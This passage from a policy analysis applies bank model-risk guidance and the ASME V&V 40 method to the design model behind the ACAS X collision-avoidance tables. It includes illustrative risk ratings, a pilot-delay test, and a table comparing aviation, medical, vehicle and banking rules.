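The effort depends on how much of the bank's business the model affects and on its purpose. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains that a bank could classify a model as immaterial and do little more than list it and monitor its performance. The guidance also asks banks to consider several models together, because they may share an assumption. ACAS X has an extreme form of this problem, since two aircraft in the same encounter may both use tables with the same mistake.

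However, the guidance is not enforceable. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two regulators, promised a request for information on those technologies. After 15 years with SR 11-7, the regulators kept the principle that someone should examine the model itself, but gave banks more freedom to decide how thoroughly.

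### Rating the ACAS X design model

The V&V 40 method can be applied to ACAS X even though no rule requires it. The ratings below are illustrative and do not come from any regulator. In them, a missing or incorrect advisory counts as having serious consequences, consistent with the FAA's "hazardous" classification.

| Decision | Influence of the design model | Consequence of an error | Model risk |
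|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the present table in place of TCAS II | Low, because separate simulations and flight tests support the decision | High | Medium |
| Trust the table in encounters that the tests hardly sampled | High, because little else supports the advisory | High | High |
| Accept a recomputed table after reduced testing | High, because the model has to replace the missing tests | High | High |
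| Use the model's own NMAC probability as the system's real risk | High | High | High |
| Choose which encounters to simulate next | Low, if the main test set stays in place | Low | Low |

Those who think the comparison is enough can cite the first rating, and their opponents the second. Both ratings apply to the same approval, because a regulator who allows the table allows it in every encounter. The medium rating averages over encounters, so it can hide rare ones, as an average NMAC rate can. An assessor should therefore rate well-tested and poorly tested encounters separately.

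The rating determines how much evidence each assumption needs. The delay before pilots respond to a first advisory is a good example because recordings exist. The results in the last column are for the 2011 prototype's design model, which may differ from the model behind the current table.

| Model risk | Evidence required | Result for the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The average delay is plausible | Passes, since TCAS also assumes five seconds |
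| Medium | The average delay matches recordings | Passes, at about five seconds in both |
| High | The spread of delays also matches | Fails, with a standard deviation of 5.5 seconds against a recorded 1.5 |

The recorded spread comes from only 79 advisories, but that is enough to show the failure. If the delays roughly follow a bell curve, the standard error of the recorded spread is about 0.1 seconds, far too small to explain a gap of four.

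This failure would require the developers to compute a trial table with the recorded delays and see whether the advisories change enough to matter, but it would not be a reason to reject the original table. An assessor who checked only the average delay would not have asked for the trial table.

V&V 40 also covers programming errors and errors from the grid. To look for programming errors, an assessor could run the solver on the York problem, whose answers fit on one page, and then recompute the real table independently. The assessor could not quote the prototype's NMAC probability as the real risk, because von Essen and Giannakopoulou found that coarse grids exaggerate it.

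V&V 40 is less useful than the banking guidance for assessing the penalties, because they are not predictions. Under the banking guidance, reviewers should assess qualitative judgements as part of the design, and use outcomes to check those on which the design relies heavily. For ACAS X, that would mean giving a written reason for each penalty and comparing the alert rate it was meant to produce with the rate in service.

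### Cost, secrecy and missing thresholds

Developers have reason to worry about the cost of such an assessment. Much of the computing is cheap, at least for the prototype, but good recordings of pilots are scarce, and so are people who can judge a probabilistic model and explain it to a committee. ACAS X manufacturers can share the cost, because one design team supplies the table to all of them and a single assessment would be enough. A small company that computes its own policy for a drone would bear the whole cost. The influence-and-consequence method reduces that burden somewhat, since a light drone over empty fields can do less harm than an airliner. The bank regulators made a similar allowance with their $30 billion threshold.

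Secrecy is a weak objection to examining the design model of ACAS X, because Lincoln Laboratory developed the system with public money and its early design models are in published papers. A private developer may have more to protect. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a bank may not receive the code, data or methods behind a product it buys, but still expects the bank to understand the product's design and development data and to compare its predictions with outcomes. An aviation regulator could examine a design model in confidence, as it already does with other proprietary designs. EASA suggests asking early what the authority can review directly and what may need independent assessment. But other researchers could not check a model that was kept confidential. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou could rebuild and check the prototype's design model only because its developers had published it.

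The lack of agreed thresholds is the hardest objection to answer. V&V 40 and the EU vehicle rules leave the developer to propose and justify an acceptable error, and the banking guidance refers to thresholds that each bank sets. A developer can therefore choose a limit that its model already meets. Agreeing on the limit before the test prevents the most obvious abuse, but someone still has to decide what it should be.

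For a policy, the limit could apply to the harm an error does rather than its size. A regulator might accept a model only if replacing its assumptions with recorded behaviour and computing a new table would prevent no more than five NMACs per million encounters overall, and no more than 20 in any named kind of encounter. These figures are invented, and a regulator would have to justify its own. Direct assessment has no ready-made standard like TCAS, so there is good reason to require developers only to report the results at first, and to set a pass mark after several systems have been assessed.

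A fixed limit might also penalise engineers' deliberate changes to the motion model. Under the banking guidance, a bank that similarly adapts a purchased model to its own needs should document, justify and evaluate the changes. An aviation rule could require the same record.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Status | What triggers it | Evidence about the model | Does it reach a model used only in development? |
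|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's learning assurance | Guidance and proposals, not binding by September 2026 | AI in an aviation system | Representative training data; performance on new inputs; stable behaviour | Possibly, if the model is the training environment for reinforcement learning; probably not for dynamic programming |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Described as forthcoming in 2026 | Machine learning in aircraft systems and equipment | A development and assurance process for machine learning | Unclear until publication |
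| ASME V&V 40 | Published in 2018; voluntary | A simulation that supports a decision about a medical device | Up to 13 factors, with goals that rise with influence and consequence | Only if the decision also relies on the model |
| FDA guidance on device simulations | Final since 2023; not binding | A simulation in a submission to the FDA | Checks of the code and calculations; comparison with tests | No |
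| FDA guidance on AI for drugs | Draft of January 2025 | AI that produces information for a regulatory decision | A plan based on influence and consequence; evidence on data and performance | No; it excludes drug discovery |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force; binding | Simulation used as evidence for approving an automated vehicle | Data sources, code checks, comparison with physical tests, uncertainty | No, unless the same simulator is also the test model |
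| UN Regulations 157 and 171 | In force; binding in countries that apply them | Simulation used as evidence for approval | Agreement with physical tests | No, unless the same simulator is also the test model |
| US bank guidance, which replaced SR 11-7 | Issued in April 2026; not enforceable | A bank's use of a complex quantitative model | Conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis, ongoing monitoring | Yes, if statistical, economic or financial theory underlies the design of the software in use |
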